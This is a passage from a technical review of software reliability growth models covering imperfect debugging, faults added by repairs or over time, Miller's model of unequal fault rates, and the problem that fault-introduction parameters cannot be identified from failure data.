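That date is earlier than the 62.1 units given by perfect repair at the basic testing cost, because at p = 0.85 the formula raises the cost of testing from $10 to $67 per unit. Imperfect repair by itself would delay release, to 73.1 units if testing still cost $10. The formula, C/(1 − p), is a convenient assumption rather than a measured cost.

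The choice of p has a moderate effect on the total cost. Kapur and colleagues used separate costs for successful and failed repairs and held the release time at 67.7 units. The total fell from $37,037 at p = 0.7 to $33,653 at p = 0.85, then rose to $36,123 at p = 0.95. The company pays more for repeated repairs when p is below its best level and more for testing when p is above it.

Kapur and colleagues objected that Xie and Yang had used Ohba and Chou's equation, which describes added faults, while writing about faults that programmers fail to fix. They also objected that the cheapest release date left the program with a reliability of only 0.91, which may be too low for its users, so they added a minimum reliability to their own model. When that minimum decides the release date, worse repairs do delay release. Lowering p from 0.9 to 0.855 moved the date from 40.7 to 42.9 hours of computer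 time. Such models are still commonly used to set release dates. Samal (2025), in *Software Reliability Growth Model Considering Imperfect Debugging and Fault Removal Efficiency*, derives a release date from a model that includes both added faults and a test team that learns.

Their main objection was that managers should estimate p from failure data instead of choosing it to minimise cost. This is reasonable, because a team cannot simply choose the repair quality that minimises cost. But failure counts alone cannot determine p in these models, so the team would have to check individual repairs and record which ones worked.

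## 1984 to 1994: endless-looking failures from a finite stock

Research in the 1980s offered an explanation for why a program might go on failing for years without repairs adding faults. Some faults cause failures many thousands of times as often as others, and those that rarely cause failures can keep a program failing for decades even if every repair is perfect. The models of harmful repair described above leave out this variation and give every fault the same detection rate, b. With the usual 100 faults, a rate of 0.05 per day and perfect repairs, less than one fault remains on average after 100 days. Years of failures would then seem to need another explanation, such as repairs that add faults.

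### How much faults differ

In 1984 Ed Adams of IBM published a study of faults and failures in the company's software. Hatton (2001) reports in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* that about 2% of the faults caused most of the failures, and that a third failed so rarely that in practice they never failed.

Ordinary failure records are a poor guide to the rate of a rare fault, because programmers may remove the fault after its first failure, leaving only one waiting time from which to estimate the rate. Nagel and Skrivan (1982), in *Software reliability*, a report for NASA, avoided this problem by testing the same program from scratch many times. They found that fault rates varied widely and concluded that this invalidated many popular reliability models. Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan (1984), in *Software Reliability*, extended the work from six programs to twelve.

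Programmers at Boeing wrote each program to a fixed specification. In most cases, an older program that had been in use for some time supplied the correct answers. The testers gave both programs the same random inputs. When the new program failed, they corrected the fault and continued until they reached a stopping point. They then restored the original program and started again with fresh inputs, for a total of 50 runs. Most faults turned up in several runs, so the testers could estimate how often each one caused a failure.

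One of these programs performed calculations about earth satellites. Its author had more than 20 years' experience and wrote it in assembly language. The 50 runs exposed 15 faults. The most frequent caused a failure in 47% of executions and the rarest in about four per million. The three rarest each appeared only once, so their rates are rough. On average, the first failure came after 1.4 executions, the fifth after another 100 and the eighth after another 3,061. A typical run found only eight of the 15 faults, and a tester who saw only that run could not have known about the other seven.

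Nagel and colleagues found that each correction tended to lower a program's failure rate by the same proportion, rather than by the same amount, as it would if all faults had equal rates. In the satellite program, each of the first seven corrections cut the rate to about a third of its previous value on average. Dunham and Lauterbach (1988), in *An Experiment in Software Reliability*, found the same pattern in programs for a radar-tracking problem, using 100 runs of 10,000 test cases each, and also rejected equal fault rates. The equal-rate model of Jelinski and Moranda has persisted partly because it is easy to explain. The blog post *deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (Shape of Code, 2025) calls it a great example but reports that it does not match the available data sets.

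Some repairs in the Boeing experiments were imperfect. In a second programmer's version of the satellite program, a mistake in calculating a longitude caused a failure in 18% of executions. The correction had to be refined three times, for cases that arose in about 0.2%, 0.02% and 0.003% of executions. An incomplete repair can turn a frequent fault into a rare one, but this explains only some of the rare faults. In the first programmer's version, three of the 15 faults required refinements of earlier corrections, and the failure rates of the other 12 still ranged from 47% to four per million executions.

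### Miller's model: a separate rate for each fault

Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, a NASA report that became a journal paper in 1986, worked out what unequal rates do to the failure curve. In Miller's model, fault i causes failures at its own constant rate, λᵢ, independently of the other faults. The waiting time until its first failure is therefore exponential, and the chance that this failure has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−λᵢt). Programmers then remove the fault and add no others, so each fault causes at most one failure. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of failures:

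m(t) = Σ (1 − e^(−λᵢt)).

If all the rates are equal, this is Goel and Okumoto's curve. If they differ, frequent faults make the curve rise steeply at the start and rare ones give it a long tail.

A hypothetical program has 60 faults. Ten of them cause failures at a rate of 0.1 per hour, ten at 0.01, and so on down to ten at 0.000001. The last column of the table shows a logarithmic curve for comparison.

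| Hours of use | Expected failures | Faults remaining | Failures per 1,000 hours | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.4 | 42.6 | 47 | 17.4 |
| 1,000 | 27.4 | 32.6 | 4.7 | 27.3 |
| 10,000 | 37.4 | 22.6 | 0.47 | 37.3 |
| 100,000 | 47.3 | 12.7 | 0.046 | 47.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 56.3 | 3.7 | 0.004 | 57.3 |
| 10,000,000 | 60.0 | 0.0 | almost 0 | 67.3 |

From 100 to 100,000 hours, each tenfold increase in time adds roughly ten failures. After 1,000 hours, nearly all the faults with rates of 0.1 and 0.01 are gone, those with a rate of 0.001 are partly gone, and the rest have hardly begun to cause failures. Ten times as much use exposes many of the faults in the group with the next lower rate.

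This program cannot fail more than 60 times, but the curve shows no sign of that limit in the first 100,000 hours, which is more than 11 years of continuous use. A thousand machines together accumulate ten million hours in about 14 months, so a widely used product could exhaust such a stock of faults, provided that every machine receives each repair promptly and nobody adds new code.

Miller did not expect the model's assumptions to hold exactly. In experiments at NASA, Gerard Migneault had seen two faults together cause more failures than the two caused separately in total. Dunham and Lauterbach also found faults that interacted, and ran about 12 million extra test cases to investigate them. The waiting times can also deviate from an exponential distribution if the inputs change systematically over time.

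### Why a logarithmic curve fits a finite program

The last column of the table comes from the logarithmic model of Musa and Okumoto, an infinite-failure model:

m(t) = k ln(1 + t/c).

Here k is 4.34, which makes the curve rise by ten failures for each tenfold increase in time once t is much larger than c. With c set to 1.86 hours, the two curves match at 100 hours and then stay within 0.4 of a failure of each other up to 100,000 hours. The number of failures by that time has a standard deviation of 1.8, so an observer could not tell from the count which model was correct. Even at a million hours, the curves differ by only one failure.

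The two models are close because the logarithmic one continues the same pattern of rates without end. Suppose the program also had ten faults at a rate of 0.0000001 per hour, ten at a tenth of that, and so on for ever. It would have infinitely many faults, but their combined rate would still be only 1.11 failures per hour, so the number of failures in any finite time would be finite. Miller derived the Musa–Okumoto curve from a smooth version of this pattern, in which the density of faults with rate λ is

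(k/λ) e^(−cλ).

Among the rare faults, this puts about the same number in every tenfold range of rates. With k at 4.34, the number is ten.

Miller treated an infinite stock of faults as either a physical description or a convenient approximation to a large finite stock, and proved that the approximation works. As a finite program includes more and more faults from an infinite list, the probability distribution of its failures approaches that of the program with the whole list.

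Miller also placed the best-known models in a single family with three parameters. When one of these parameters is positive, the number of faults is finite. At zero the model is Musa and Okumoto's, and below zero the number of failures grows even faster. The curves change smoothly as the parameter passes through zero, so Miller wrote that over a limited period there is "no sharp demarcation between infinite and finite event models". An infinite-failure model could even fit failures generated by a finite model better than the finite model itself did.

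Real fault rates seem to follow more than one pattern. Miller pointed out that the rates in the NASA experiments were roughly geometric, with each fault's rate a fixed fraction of the one before, and that the total number of failures then grows logarithmically in the long run. In IBM's data, R. W. Phillips had found that the number of faults with a given rate was proportional to an inverse power of that rate. The total number of failures then grows as a power of time. If the power is 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in time doubles the total. Both patterns would produce endless failures if they continued to ever lower rates, but testers can check them only for faults that have already caused a failure.

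### Underestimating the faults that remain

An engineer who assumes equal rates can badly underestimate the number of faults left in a program like the one with 60 faults. The expected number of failures is 24.4 by 500 hours and 27.4 by 1,000 hours. A Goel–Okumoto curve through these two points levels off at 27.8, which implies that less than half a fault remains, but almost 33 remain, and ten more failures are expected in the next 9,000 hours. Littlewood and Sofer found the same problem in one of Musa's records and attributed much of it to the estimation method, but unequal rates could have the same effect.

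Unequal rates also make high reliability take longer to reach by testing. If every fault has a rate of 0.05 per day, a program's failure rate falls tenfold every 46 days. In the example with 60 faults, each tenfold fall requires ten times as much total testing time, at least until the rarest group begins to run out. Miller's *Making statistical inferences about software reliability* used the same model to show how difficult it is to verify statistically that software is reliable enough for digital avionics in commercial aircraft.

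### Do infinite-failure models imply weak repair?

Despite Miller's results, people still associated infinite-failure models with poor repair. A program has a finite amount of code, so it was natural to suppose that endless failures meant programmers were leaving faults in place or adding new ones. Another suggested cause was very uneven usage, in which users hardly ever reach some parts of the program.

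Jones and Gregory (1994), in *Infinite-failure models for a finite world*, disputed both explanations. Working at the telecommunications company BNR, they simulated customer use and black-box testing, in which testers choose inputs without looking at the code. They found infinite-failure models appropriate when repair was perfect or nearly perfect and usage was uniform across the vast majority of the system. They had first presented this result at a conference in 1993.

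The simulation shows that such a curve requires neither weak repair nor very uneven usage. It cannot show how often real projects produce one without them, because that depends on those projects' fault rates and repairs.

The Boeing experiments provide some evidence from real programs that usage affects which faults are rare, but that even uniform usage leaves some faults far rarer than others. In the first study, the testers chose locations for two satellite programs uniformly over the earth's surface, apart from rounding, and fault rates within each program still differed by a factor of more than 1,000. Nagel and colleagues later repeated the tests with more locations near the equator. One fault's rate fell from 8% of executions to 1.3%, and another's rose from 0.02% to 0.11%, but the overall failure rate still declined in roughly the same pattern as faults were corrected.

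The definition of an infinite-failure model does not involve repair quality, so an engineer can choose a logarithmic curve because it predicts well, without taking a view on whether repairs add faults.

### What a rising curve can reveal about repairs

The total number of failures can keep rising because repairs add new faults, as in Ohba and Chou's model when each repair adds about one fault. It can also keep rising when every repair is perfect, if the program has many rare faults. A curve that keeps rising is therefore not, by itself, evidence of harmful repairs.

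The failure rate is more informative, because Miller proved that in this model the expected rate must fall, and ever more slowly, as long as usage stays the same. A sustained rise therefore needs another explanation. Repairs may be adding faults, but people may also be using the program more heavily, or developers may have added new code.

A level failure rate is harder to interpret. Suppose a program has 50,000 faults, each with a rate of 0.000001 per hour. It fails about 50 times in the first 1,000 hours, and repairing those 50 faults perfectly lowers the failure rate by only 0.1%. Its failure record would look just like that of a program whose repairs add as many faults as they remove.

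A team that has kept the original version of its program can run each failing input on that version. If the original fails in the same way, the fault was probably there from the start. If the original handles the input correctly, a later change to the code is the most likely cause.

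## 1992 to 2003: Yamada's and Pham's models of growing fault content

Programmers change code to add features or keep up with other software, as well as to repair faults. Ohba and Chou's model includes only the repairs, so no new faults appear unless something fails. In 1992 Yamada, Tokuno and Osaki published two models in which the number of faults grows with time, regardless of how many repairs programmers make. Hoang Pham of Rutgers University and several co-authors later set an upper limit on this growth, accounted for testers improving with practice, and distinguished repairs that fail from repairs that add faults.

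### One equation for all the models

These models all treat failures as a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, and they share one equation for the expected number of failures:

dm/dt = b(t)[a(t) − p·m(t)], with m(0) = 0.

Here a(t) is the fault content. By time t the program has failed m(t) times on average, and each repair removes its fault with probability p, so a(t) − p·m(t) faults remain. Each causes failures at the rate b(t), which may now change during testing.

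The earlier Poisson models are special cases of the general form with a constant detection rate b. Setting a(t) = a and p = 1 gives Goel and Okumoto's model. Lowering p from there gives Kapur and Garg's model of failed repairs, and setting a(t) = a + αm(t) with p = 1 gives Ohba and Chou's. *Software reliability model for open-source software* (Song, Kim and Chang, 2023) credits the general form with p = 1 to Pham and Zhang.

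It helps to rewrite the equation in terms of the remaining faults, r = a(t) − p·m(t). Differentiating gives

dr/dt = a′(t) − p·b(t)·r,

where a′(t) is the number of faults added per day. The second term is the number removed per day. Whether failures ever end depends on how these two terms compare in the long run.

### Faults that arrive with time

Yamada, Tokuno and Osaki kept b constant and assumed that every repair removes its fault. In their linear model the fault content is

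a(t) = a(1 + γt),

so the program gains aγ faults per day. With 100 initial faults and γ = 0.005, that is one new fault every two days. The balance equation becomes dr/dt = aγ − br, and its solution is

r = aγ/b + a(1 − γ/b)e^(−bt).

The second term dies away and the first does not. Subtracting r from the fault content gives the expected number of failures:

m(t) = a(1 − γ/b)(1 − e^(−bt)) + aγt.

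With b at the usual 0.05 per day, the number of remaining faults settles at 10, because half a fault arrives each day and each fault remains for an average of 20 days before it causes a failure. Together, these faults cause 0.5 failures per day, the same rate at which new faults arrive. Better testing would not change this long-run failure rate, because doubling b would halve the number of remaining faults but make each cause a failure twice as soon.

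The exponential model has

a(t) = ae^(γt),

so the fault content grows by a fixed percentage per day, here 0.5%, and doubles every 139 days. Solving dr/dt = aγe^(γt) − br in the same way gives

r = a[γe^(γt) + be^(−bt)]/(b + γ)

and

m(t) = ab(e^(γt) − e^(−bt))/(b + γ).

At first the falling term dominates, because repairs are clearing the 100 original faults. The number of remaining faults reaches its minimum when the two terms change at equal and opposite rates, which happens at

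t = 2 ln(b/γ)/(b + γ).

With these values, the number of faults falls to a minimum of 15.2 on day 84 and then keeps rising. On day 480 the program again has 100 faults, although programmers have removed 1,000 by then.

| Day | Faults remaining, perfect repair and no growth | Faults remaining, linear growth | Faults remaining, exponential growth | Failures per day, linear | Failures per day, exponential |
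|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 36.8 | 43.1 | 43.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 50 | 8.2 | 17.4 | 19.1 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 84 | 1.5 | 11.3 | 15.2 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 24.7 | 0.50 | 1.24 |
| 365 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 56.4 | 0.50 | 2.82 |

Both models predict about 67 failures in the first 20 days, as does Ohba and Chou's model with α at 0.14. The early part of a failure record therefore helps little in choosing among the three, even though Ohba and Chou's curve eventually levels off and the other two never do.

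In these two models, failures continue forever whenever γ is above zero. Every repair works and adds no faults, but new faults keep arriving from outside the repair process. In Kremer's birth–death process, endless failures required harmful repairs. A program that runs out of faults stays free of them under Kremer's assumptions, but under linear growth it would gain a new one after two days on average.

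In the linear example, the chance of a failure-free day settles at 61%, so it never reaches a target of 95%. To reach that target, the team would have to add fewer than about one fault every 20 days. It could also stop adding faults entirely by freezing all other changes and making only perfect repairs. If it did so on day 100, with 10.6 faults remaining, the program would reach the target in another 46 days.

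### What could add faults on a schedule?

New development is the most obvious candidate. Song and colleagues took their data from the issue tracker of Apache IoTDB, an open-source database for time-series data, covering January 2019 to January 2022. They built four data sets from different combinations of bugs, new features and improvements. The totals imply 118 bugs, 142 new features and 235 improvements, so about three quarters of the issues were not bugs. A feature request, though not itself a failure, gives programmers another chance to add a fault when they carry it out, and the number of such chances need not fall as the program becomes more reliable.

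On this reading, the linear model describes a program that grows by the same amount of code each day, with the same number of faults per line. The exponential model describes one that grows by a fixed percentage each day. Its failure rate eventually rises because the program is getting bigger, even though the number of remaining faults per line falls to about an eleventh of its initial value.

Oddly, the formulas make the number of faults added per day proportional to a, the number the program started with. That makes some sense if the same programmers write the new code, since a team that left many faults in the first version may well leave many in the additions, but less if the initial faults came from another supplier.

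Descriptions of the models usually attribute the new faults to repairs, however. In *Parameter Estimation and Prediction for NHPP Software Reliability Model*, Song and Chang (2014) state the exponential model's assumption that removing detected errors may introduce new ones. If repairs were the only source, the linear model would imply that the average repair adds more new faults as time passes. At the start, five repairs and half a new fault per day give 0.1 new faults per repair. This ratio rises to 0.58 by day 50 and 0.94 by day 100, and approaches 1 in the long run. In the exponential model, it passes 1 on day 84 and approaches 1.1. Hou and colleagues, by contrast, expected programmers to improve with practice.

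The long-run figures of 1 and 1.1 are also values of α in Ohba and Chou's model, where 1 gives a constant failure rate and 1.1 gives one that grows by 0.5% a day. In the long run, a program that keeps gaining new code can therefore fail in the same pattern as one whose repairs add as many faults as they remove.

Yamada later described another version, for software in operation, that separates failures due to the original faults from failures due to faults introduced by imperfect debugging. It assumes that the second kind occur randomly throughout operation, and so gives them a constant rate. It also assumes that nobody can tell which kind of fault caused a given failure. When the original faults follow Goel and Okumoto's model, this version produces the same curve as the linear model from different parameter values. For example, 90 original faults plus a constant 0.5 failures per day give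 the same m(t) as 100 original faults plus half a new fault per day, so an engineer who fits the curve cannot tell from it whether the program started with 90 faults or 100.

If t counts hours of test execution, as it does in many failure records, a constant γ also means that new faults enter the code only while tests are running. Ordinary development does not explain this, because developers write new code even in weeks when testers are busy elsewhere.

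When new faults arrive with time rather than through repairs, no failure leads to another, which suits the Poisson process better. If the faults arrive as an independent Poisson process, the failures can still form an exact nonhomogeneous Poisson process, as they do under perfect repair.

### Testers who learn

With a constant detection rate, b, the models above predict the most failures per day at the start, unless the number of faults grows quickly. In many projects, however, the cumulative number of failures follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, and then flattening.

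Pham, Nordmann and Zhang (1999), in *A general imperfect-software-debugging model with S-shaped fault-detection rate*, combined growing fault content with such a slow start. They attributed it to learning, by which they meant that testing becomes more efficient as it goes on. Their model uses Yamada, Tokuno and Osaki's linear growth, a(1 + γt), and a detection rate of

b(t) = b/(1 + βe^(−bt)).

This rate begins at b/(1 + β) and climbs towards b. If β is 9, testers initially trigger each fault at a tenth of the final rate and reach half the final rate after 44 days.

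The solution is surprisingly simple. Multiply m by e^(bt) + β and differentiate, using the general equation with p = 1. The terms in m cancel, which leaves

d/dt[(e^(bt) + β)m] = be^(bt)a(t).

The right-hand side does not contain β. Whatever the fault content does over time, learning therefore just divides the constant-rate solution by 1 + βe^(−bt). For linear growth the result is

m(t) = [a(1 − γ/b)(1 − e^(−bt)) + aγt]/(1 + βe^(−bt)).

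The divisor falls from 1 + β to 1, so learning delays failures but does not prevent them. The number of remaining faults still approaches aγ/b.

In the running example, with β = 9, the failure rate starts at 0.5 per day, rises to 1.8 around day 50 and falls back to 0.5 after a year. By then the program is much better, with ten faults instead of 100, but it fails as often as it did on the first day because testers trigger each fault ten times as readily. A rising failure rate can therefore be a sign of better testing, with no increase in the number of faults, which never exceeds 100 in this example.

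The slow start can also be explained without any learning by the testers. According to the university course notes *E-Notes on Software Reliability Engineering*, some faults may at first be hidden behind others. Removing the first fault then hardly lowers the failure rate, because the same test input still leads to a failure, now from the fault behind it. In the billing program, the division by zero caused a crash before the invoice was printed, so a wrong tax rate for same-day customers could not show up until the division by zero was fixed.

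A hidden fault is easy to mistake for one that the repair added, because it first causes a failure soon after the repair. For most faults, running the same input on the original version shows whether the repair added them, but here the original would crash, so someone would have to look at the old code for the tax rate.

Pham and colleagues noted that published models and data allow for many learning curves, from a straight line to a logistic curve, but that some recent work had found very little learning in industrial projects with limited resources. One reason was that test inputs did not reflect how people would use the program. Even without learning, efficiency could change because of a new testing strategy, the structure of the code, or the order in which the team ran its test cases.

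This uncertainty matters for release decisions. If the detection rate rises because testers learn, the failure rate on the last day of testing is a poor estimate of the rate in use, since users lack the testers' skill.

### A ceiling on added faults

An earlier model, which Pham and Zhang published in 1997, has the same learning curve but a limit on how many faults the team will ever add. If that limit is K, the fault content is

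a(t) = a + K(1 − e^(−γt)).

The program gains Kγ faults per day at first, and this rate then declines exponentially. Song and Chang explain that testers know the program better towards the end and so introduce fewer errors. In this model, experience also helps the team find faults faster.

The expected number of failures, which Zhu and Pham (2016), in *A software reliability model with time-dependent fault detection and fault removal*, give in other symbols, is

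m(t) = [(a + K)(1 − e^(−bt)) − (Kb/(b − γ))(e^(−γt) − e^(−bt))]/(1 + βe^(−bt)).

As t grows, all the exponentials vanish and m(t) approaches a + K. Every fault, original or added, causes one failure and then disappears.

This comparison with the linear model uses a K of 100, with γ still at 0.005 and no learning. The program again gains half a fault per day at the start, but the rate falls to a quarter of a fault per day after 139 days. On day 100 it has 7.3 faults left, compared with 10.6 under linear growth, and after a year it has 1.8. It reaches the 95% target around day 476, more than a year later than if repairs were perfect and added no faults.

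Ohba and Chou's model with α = 0.5 also predicts 200 failures in total, but it predicts 184 of them by day 100, compared with only 132 in this model. The difference arises because faults here are added on a schedule, which does not speed up when the program fails often.

Pham and Zhang's model assumes a ceiling on the total number of faults, so it cannot predict endless failures, whatever values an engineer gives its parameters. That assumption seems reasonable for a product whose developers will soon stop work on it, but it is hard to justify for one that gains features every month.

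Zhu and Pham gave a different argument for a ceiling in their own model. They assumed that a program stops working if it contains more than a certain number of faults, and defined the maximum as that number. This limits the faults present at one time, but their equation applies the limit to m(t), the running total of failures. A program that never contains more than 60 faults at once can still have thousands over its lifetime if people keep removing old ones and adding new ones.

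### Separating failed repairs from harmful ones

In all the models from 1992 to 1999, p is 1, so every repair removes its fault. Zhang, Teng and Pham (2003), in *Considering fault removal efficiency in software reliability assessment*, observed that most growth models assume detected faults will eventually be removed. Their model again lets repairs add faults, but also lets a repair fail to remove its fault. They call the success rate of repairs "fault removal efficiency", which *A Software Reliability Model Using Fault Removal Efficiency* defines as the ratio of corrected to detected faults.

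The fault content is a + αm(t), as in Ohba and Chou's model, but each repair removes its fault only with probability p. The number of remaining faults is therefore

r = a + αm − pm = a − (p − α)m.

Each failure lowers r by p − α on average, so dr/dt = −(p − α)b(t)r. Write B(t) for the total of b(t) up to time t, which is simply bt when the detection rate is constant. Then

r = ae^(−(p−α)B(t)),

and solving for m gives

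m(t) = [a/(p − α)] × (1 − e^(−(p−α)B(t))).

If B(t) grows without limit and p is greater than α, the expected number of failures levels off at a/(p − α) and the expected number of remaining faults falls to zero. This limit is 1/(p − α) failures per initial fault, the same as in Kremer's model. If α equals p, the expected number of remaining faults stays at a, and failures continue at the rate ab(t). If α is greater than p, the expected number of remaining faults grows exponentially once the detection rate is steady.

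Zhang and colleagues also used an S-shaped detection rate, but they gave learning its own speed, g:

b(t) = b/(1 + βe^(−gt)).

Adding this up over time gives B(t) = (b/g) ln[(e^(gt) + β)/(1 + β)], and the full formula is

m(t) = [a/(p − α)] × {1 − [(1 + β)e^(−gt)/(1 + βe^(−gt))]^((b/g)(p−α))}.

Learning delays the approach to the plateau but does not change its level. Once testers have reached full speed, B(t) is the same as it would have been with a constant rate b and a start ln(1 + β)/g days later. With β = 9 and g = 0.05, the delay is 46 days, which moves the 95% target for p − α = 0.5 from day 183 to day 229.

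The original papers use symbols inconsistently, which can mislead anyone comparing them. The growth rate γ is written as α in the models of 1992, 1997 and 1999. In the 2003 model, α is the shape of the learning curve, β is the number of faults added per repair, c is the final detection rate and b is the speed of learning. *A Testing-Effort Based SRGM Incorporating Imperfect Debugging and Change Point* (Samal, Kushwaha and Kumar, 2023) also uses β for faults added per repair. Pham and Zhang wrote c for the initial number of faults and a for the ceiling on added ones. The order of Yamada, Tokuno and Osaki's two models can also confuse readers. *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models* (AL-Saati, 2020) lists the exponential version as model 1 and the linear one as model 2.

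An example shows why p and α should be separate parameters. Let p be 0.8 and α be 0.3. The 100 initial faults lead to 200 failures and 200 repairs, of which 160 remove their fault and 40 do not. The repairs also add 60 faults, so the program has 160 distinct faults over its life. A manager who expected one repair per initial fault would have planned for half the repairs needed. Zhang and colleagues recommended removal efficiency partly as a way to estimate this additional workload.

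These totals are averages. If a repair's chance of adding a fault doesn't depend on whether it removes the original one, the 200 failures in Kremer's model have a standard deviation of about 17, compared with 14 for a Poisson count.

### When a failed repair can also add a fault

The condition for endless failures depends on whether a repair that fails to remove a fault can still add new ones. Li and Pham (2017), in *A testing-coverage software reliability model considering fault removal efficiency and error generation*, state explicitly that a repair in their model, which has the same plateau, may add new faults whether or not it removes the old one. In Kapur and colleagues' model, only a successful removal can add a fault, and the plateau is a/[p(1 − α)].

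With p = 0.8 and α = 0.3, total failures level off at 179 in Kapur and colleagues' model and at 200 in Zhang and colleagues'. With α = 0.9, Kapur and colleagues' model still levels off, at 1,250 failures, while Zhang and colleagues' predicts exponential growth. The total grows without limit only if α is at least 1 in Kapur and colleagues' model, or at least p in Zhang and colleagues'.

The second assumption seems closer to ordinary programming. A programmer who misdiagnoses a failure still changes the code, and that change is almost as likely to break something as a correct one. If so, the lower the success rate, the fewer new faults each attempted repair can add before failures become endless. The limit is almost one fault per attempt on average when nearly all repairs work, and half a fault when half of them work.

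Values for p also need care. Li and Pham report that removal efficiency may range from 15% to 50% in unit testing, which checks small pieces of a program separately, and from 25% to 55% in testing of the whole system. If these were values of p, each fault would cause about two to seven failures before anyone removed it, even if repairs added no new faults. The figures more plausibly describe the share of a program's faults that each stage of testing finds and removes. That share can be low even if every repair works, because the tests may miss most of the faults.

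### When tests stop finding faults

All the conditions so far assume that testers could eventually find every fault. Li and Pham's model allows for faults that testers never find. It links the detection rate to coverage, the share of the code that tests have reached. If c(t) is that share, the detection rate is proportional to c′(t)/(1 − c(t)), so it falls to zero if coverage stops rising before it reaches 100%. *Modeling software reliability growth under testing coverage, fault removal efficiency* (2026) combines the same elements with uncertain operating environments.

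When nothing has been covered at the start and the constant of proportionality is 1, the number of remaining faults is

r = a(1 − c(t))^(p−α).

Suppose that p − α is 0.5 and that coverage stops at 90%. Testing then ends with 137 failures instead of 200, and 32 faults remain. The failure curve levels off just as it would for a program nearly free of faults. Even if α equalled p, failures would stop at 230, although the program would still contain 100 faults on average. Failures could resume when users run code that the testers never reached.

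A curve that levels off therefore does not show that repairs remove more faults than they add. The limits in the table apply only if testing or use keeps exposing every remaining fault, so that the detection rate does not fall toward zero.

| Model | Source of new faults | Limit of m(t) | Limit of remaining faults | Condition for endless failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and Okumoto, 1979 | None | a | 0 | Never |
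| Ohba and Chou, 1989 | Repairs, α each | a/(1 − α) if α < 1 | 0 if α < 1 | α ≥ 1 |
| Yamada, Tokuno and Osaki, 1992, linear | Time, aγ per day | None | aγ/b | γ > 0 |
| Yamada, Tokuno and Osaki, 1992, exponential | Time, a fixed percentage per day | None | None | γ > 0 |
| Pham and Zhang, 1997 | Time, at most K in total | a + K | 0 | Never |
| Pham and colleagues, 1999 | Time, aγ per day | None | aγ/b | γ > 0 |
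| Zhang and colleagues, 2003 | Repairs, α each, successful or not | a/(p − α) if α < p | 0 if α < p | α ≥ p |

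## 2003 to 2025: what failure data can show about added faults

Most of these models have a parameter for added faults, and engineers estimate it by fitting the model to a record of failures. In 2017 Li and Pham fitted twelve models, including their own, to three such records: 481 faults from 111 days of testing a monitoring and control system, 100 faults from 20 weeks of testing at Tandem, and the 328 faults from the large database program described earlier. For the same program, some models gave no added faults and others gave about one for every two repairs.

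### Fits without added faults

The maximum-likelihood fits of Yamada, Tokuno and Osaki's linear and exponential models showed no growth. On all three records, the estimate of γ was a billionth or less, and the estimates of a and b were the same as in Goel and Okumoto's model. Li and Pham compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), on which a lower score is better and each parameter adds two points. Both growth models scored exactly two points higher than Goel and Okumoto's, so the extra parameter had not improved the fit.

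For the control-system record, Goel and Okumoto's curve already predicts 26 failures in the last 31 days, but only 8 occurred. Any growth in the number of faults would raise that prediction further, so the best estimate of growth is zero, the lowest value allowed.

Pham and Zhang's model also lets testers improve with practice, but its estimates of added faults were also low. The ceiling on added faults, K, was one fault for the control system and practically zero for the other two programs. With K near zero, the model reduces to an S-shaped curve without added faults, and its two unused parameters add a penalty of four points.

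These zeros are some evidence against a steady arrival of new faults. As long as testers keep finding faults at the same speed, failures cannot stay much rarer than arrivals. In its last month, the control system failed only about once every four days. Faults added by repairs are harder to detect from failure data, because fewer of them appear as repairs become less frequent, and Goel and Okumoto's a and b absorb their effect, as Ohba and Chou's equation showed. An estimate of zero for γ is therefore little evidence about α.

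### Different repairs, identical curves

Li and Pham's own model allows for both failed repairs and added faults. When they fitted it, α ranged from 0.23 to 0.54. They took this to mean that programmers were adding one fault for every two to four they removed, and recommended more training for the testers in all three projects.

Such advice makes sense only if α is identifiable, which means that the available data could in principle determine its value. In this model it is not. Write c(t) for test coverage, as before, and β for the constant that links coverage to the detection rate (in the earlier models β was the shape of the learning curve). Then

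dm/dt = β × [c′(t)/(1 − c(t))] × [a − (p − α)m].

Multiplying β into the last bracket gives βa − β(p − α)m. The four parameters a, p, α and β therefore affect the curve only through the two products βa and β(p − α). The same is true of the solution, in which the two combinations are a/(p − α) and β(p − α):

m(t) = [a/(p − α)] × [1 − (1 − c(t))^(β(p − α))].

Halving a and p − α while doubling β leaves every value of m(t) unchanged, so the likelihood, the AIC and every other measure of fit stay the same.

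The top row of the table has Li and Pham's least-squares estimates for the control system. The other rows give exactly the same curve. The last column shows the remaining faults, which the model defines as a(t) − p·m(t), calculated using the 481 faults observed.

| Initial faults, a | p | α | β | Faults remaining on day 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 209 |
| 408 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.17 | 209 |
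| 204 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 104 |
| 985 | 1 | 0 | 0.07 | 504 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 7.1 | 5 |

No amount of data of this kind could distinguish between the rows. The introduction rate could be anything from zero to just under one, and the program could contain almost no faults or 504. When many combinations fit equally well, the engineer's result depends on where the computer's search started and stopped. For the database program, Li and Pham report p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, round numbers that may be starting values.

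Zhang, Teng and Pham's model of 2003 has the same redundancy. Its equation is

dm/dt = b(t)[a − (p − α)m],

and the final detection rate b multiplies everything on the right, so only ba and b(p − α) matter. Li and Pham fitted this model to the control-system record twice. Least squares gave 115 initial faults, with p = 0.62 and α = 0.39. Maximum likelihood gave 300 initial faults, with p = 0.86 and α = 0.24. Yet the two curves level off at similar totals, 506 and 482 failures.

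Fitting can even give an impossible parameter value. Qiu and Song (2026), in *Imperfect Debugging SRGM with FDP–FCP*, fitted Zhang, Teng and Pham's model to 136 failures of a command and control system and obtained a removal probability of 1.233, with α at 0.273. The curve depends only on the difference between these two values, 0.96, so a removal probability of 0.96 with no added faults would have fitted just as well.

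### How many faults remain?

Li and Pham reported that the control system still had 38 faults at the end of testing. They added the 408 initial faults to the 111 that 481 repairs would have introduced, which gives 519, and then subtracted all 481 detected faults. But in their model only 64% of repairs succeed, so the programmers had removed only 310 faults, and 209 remained by the model's definition.

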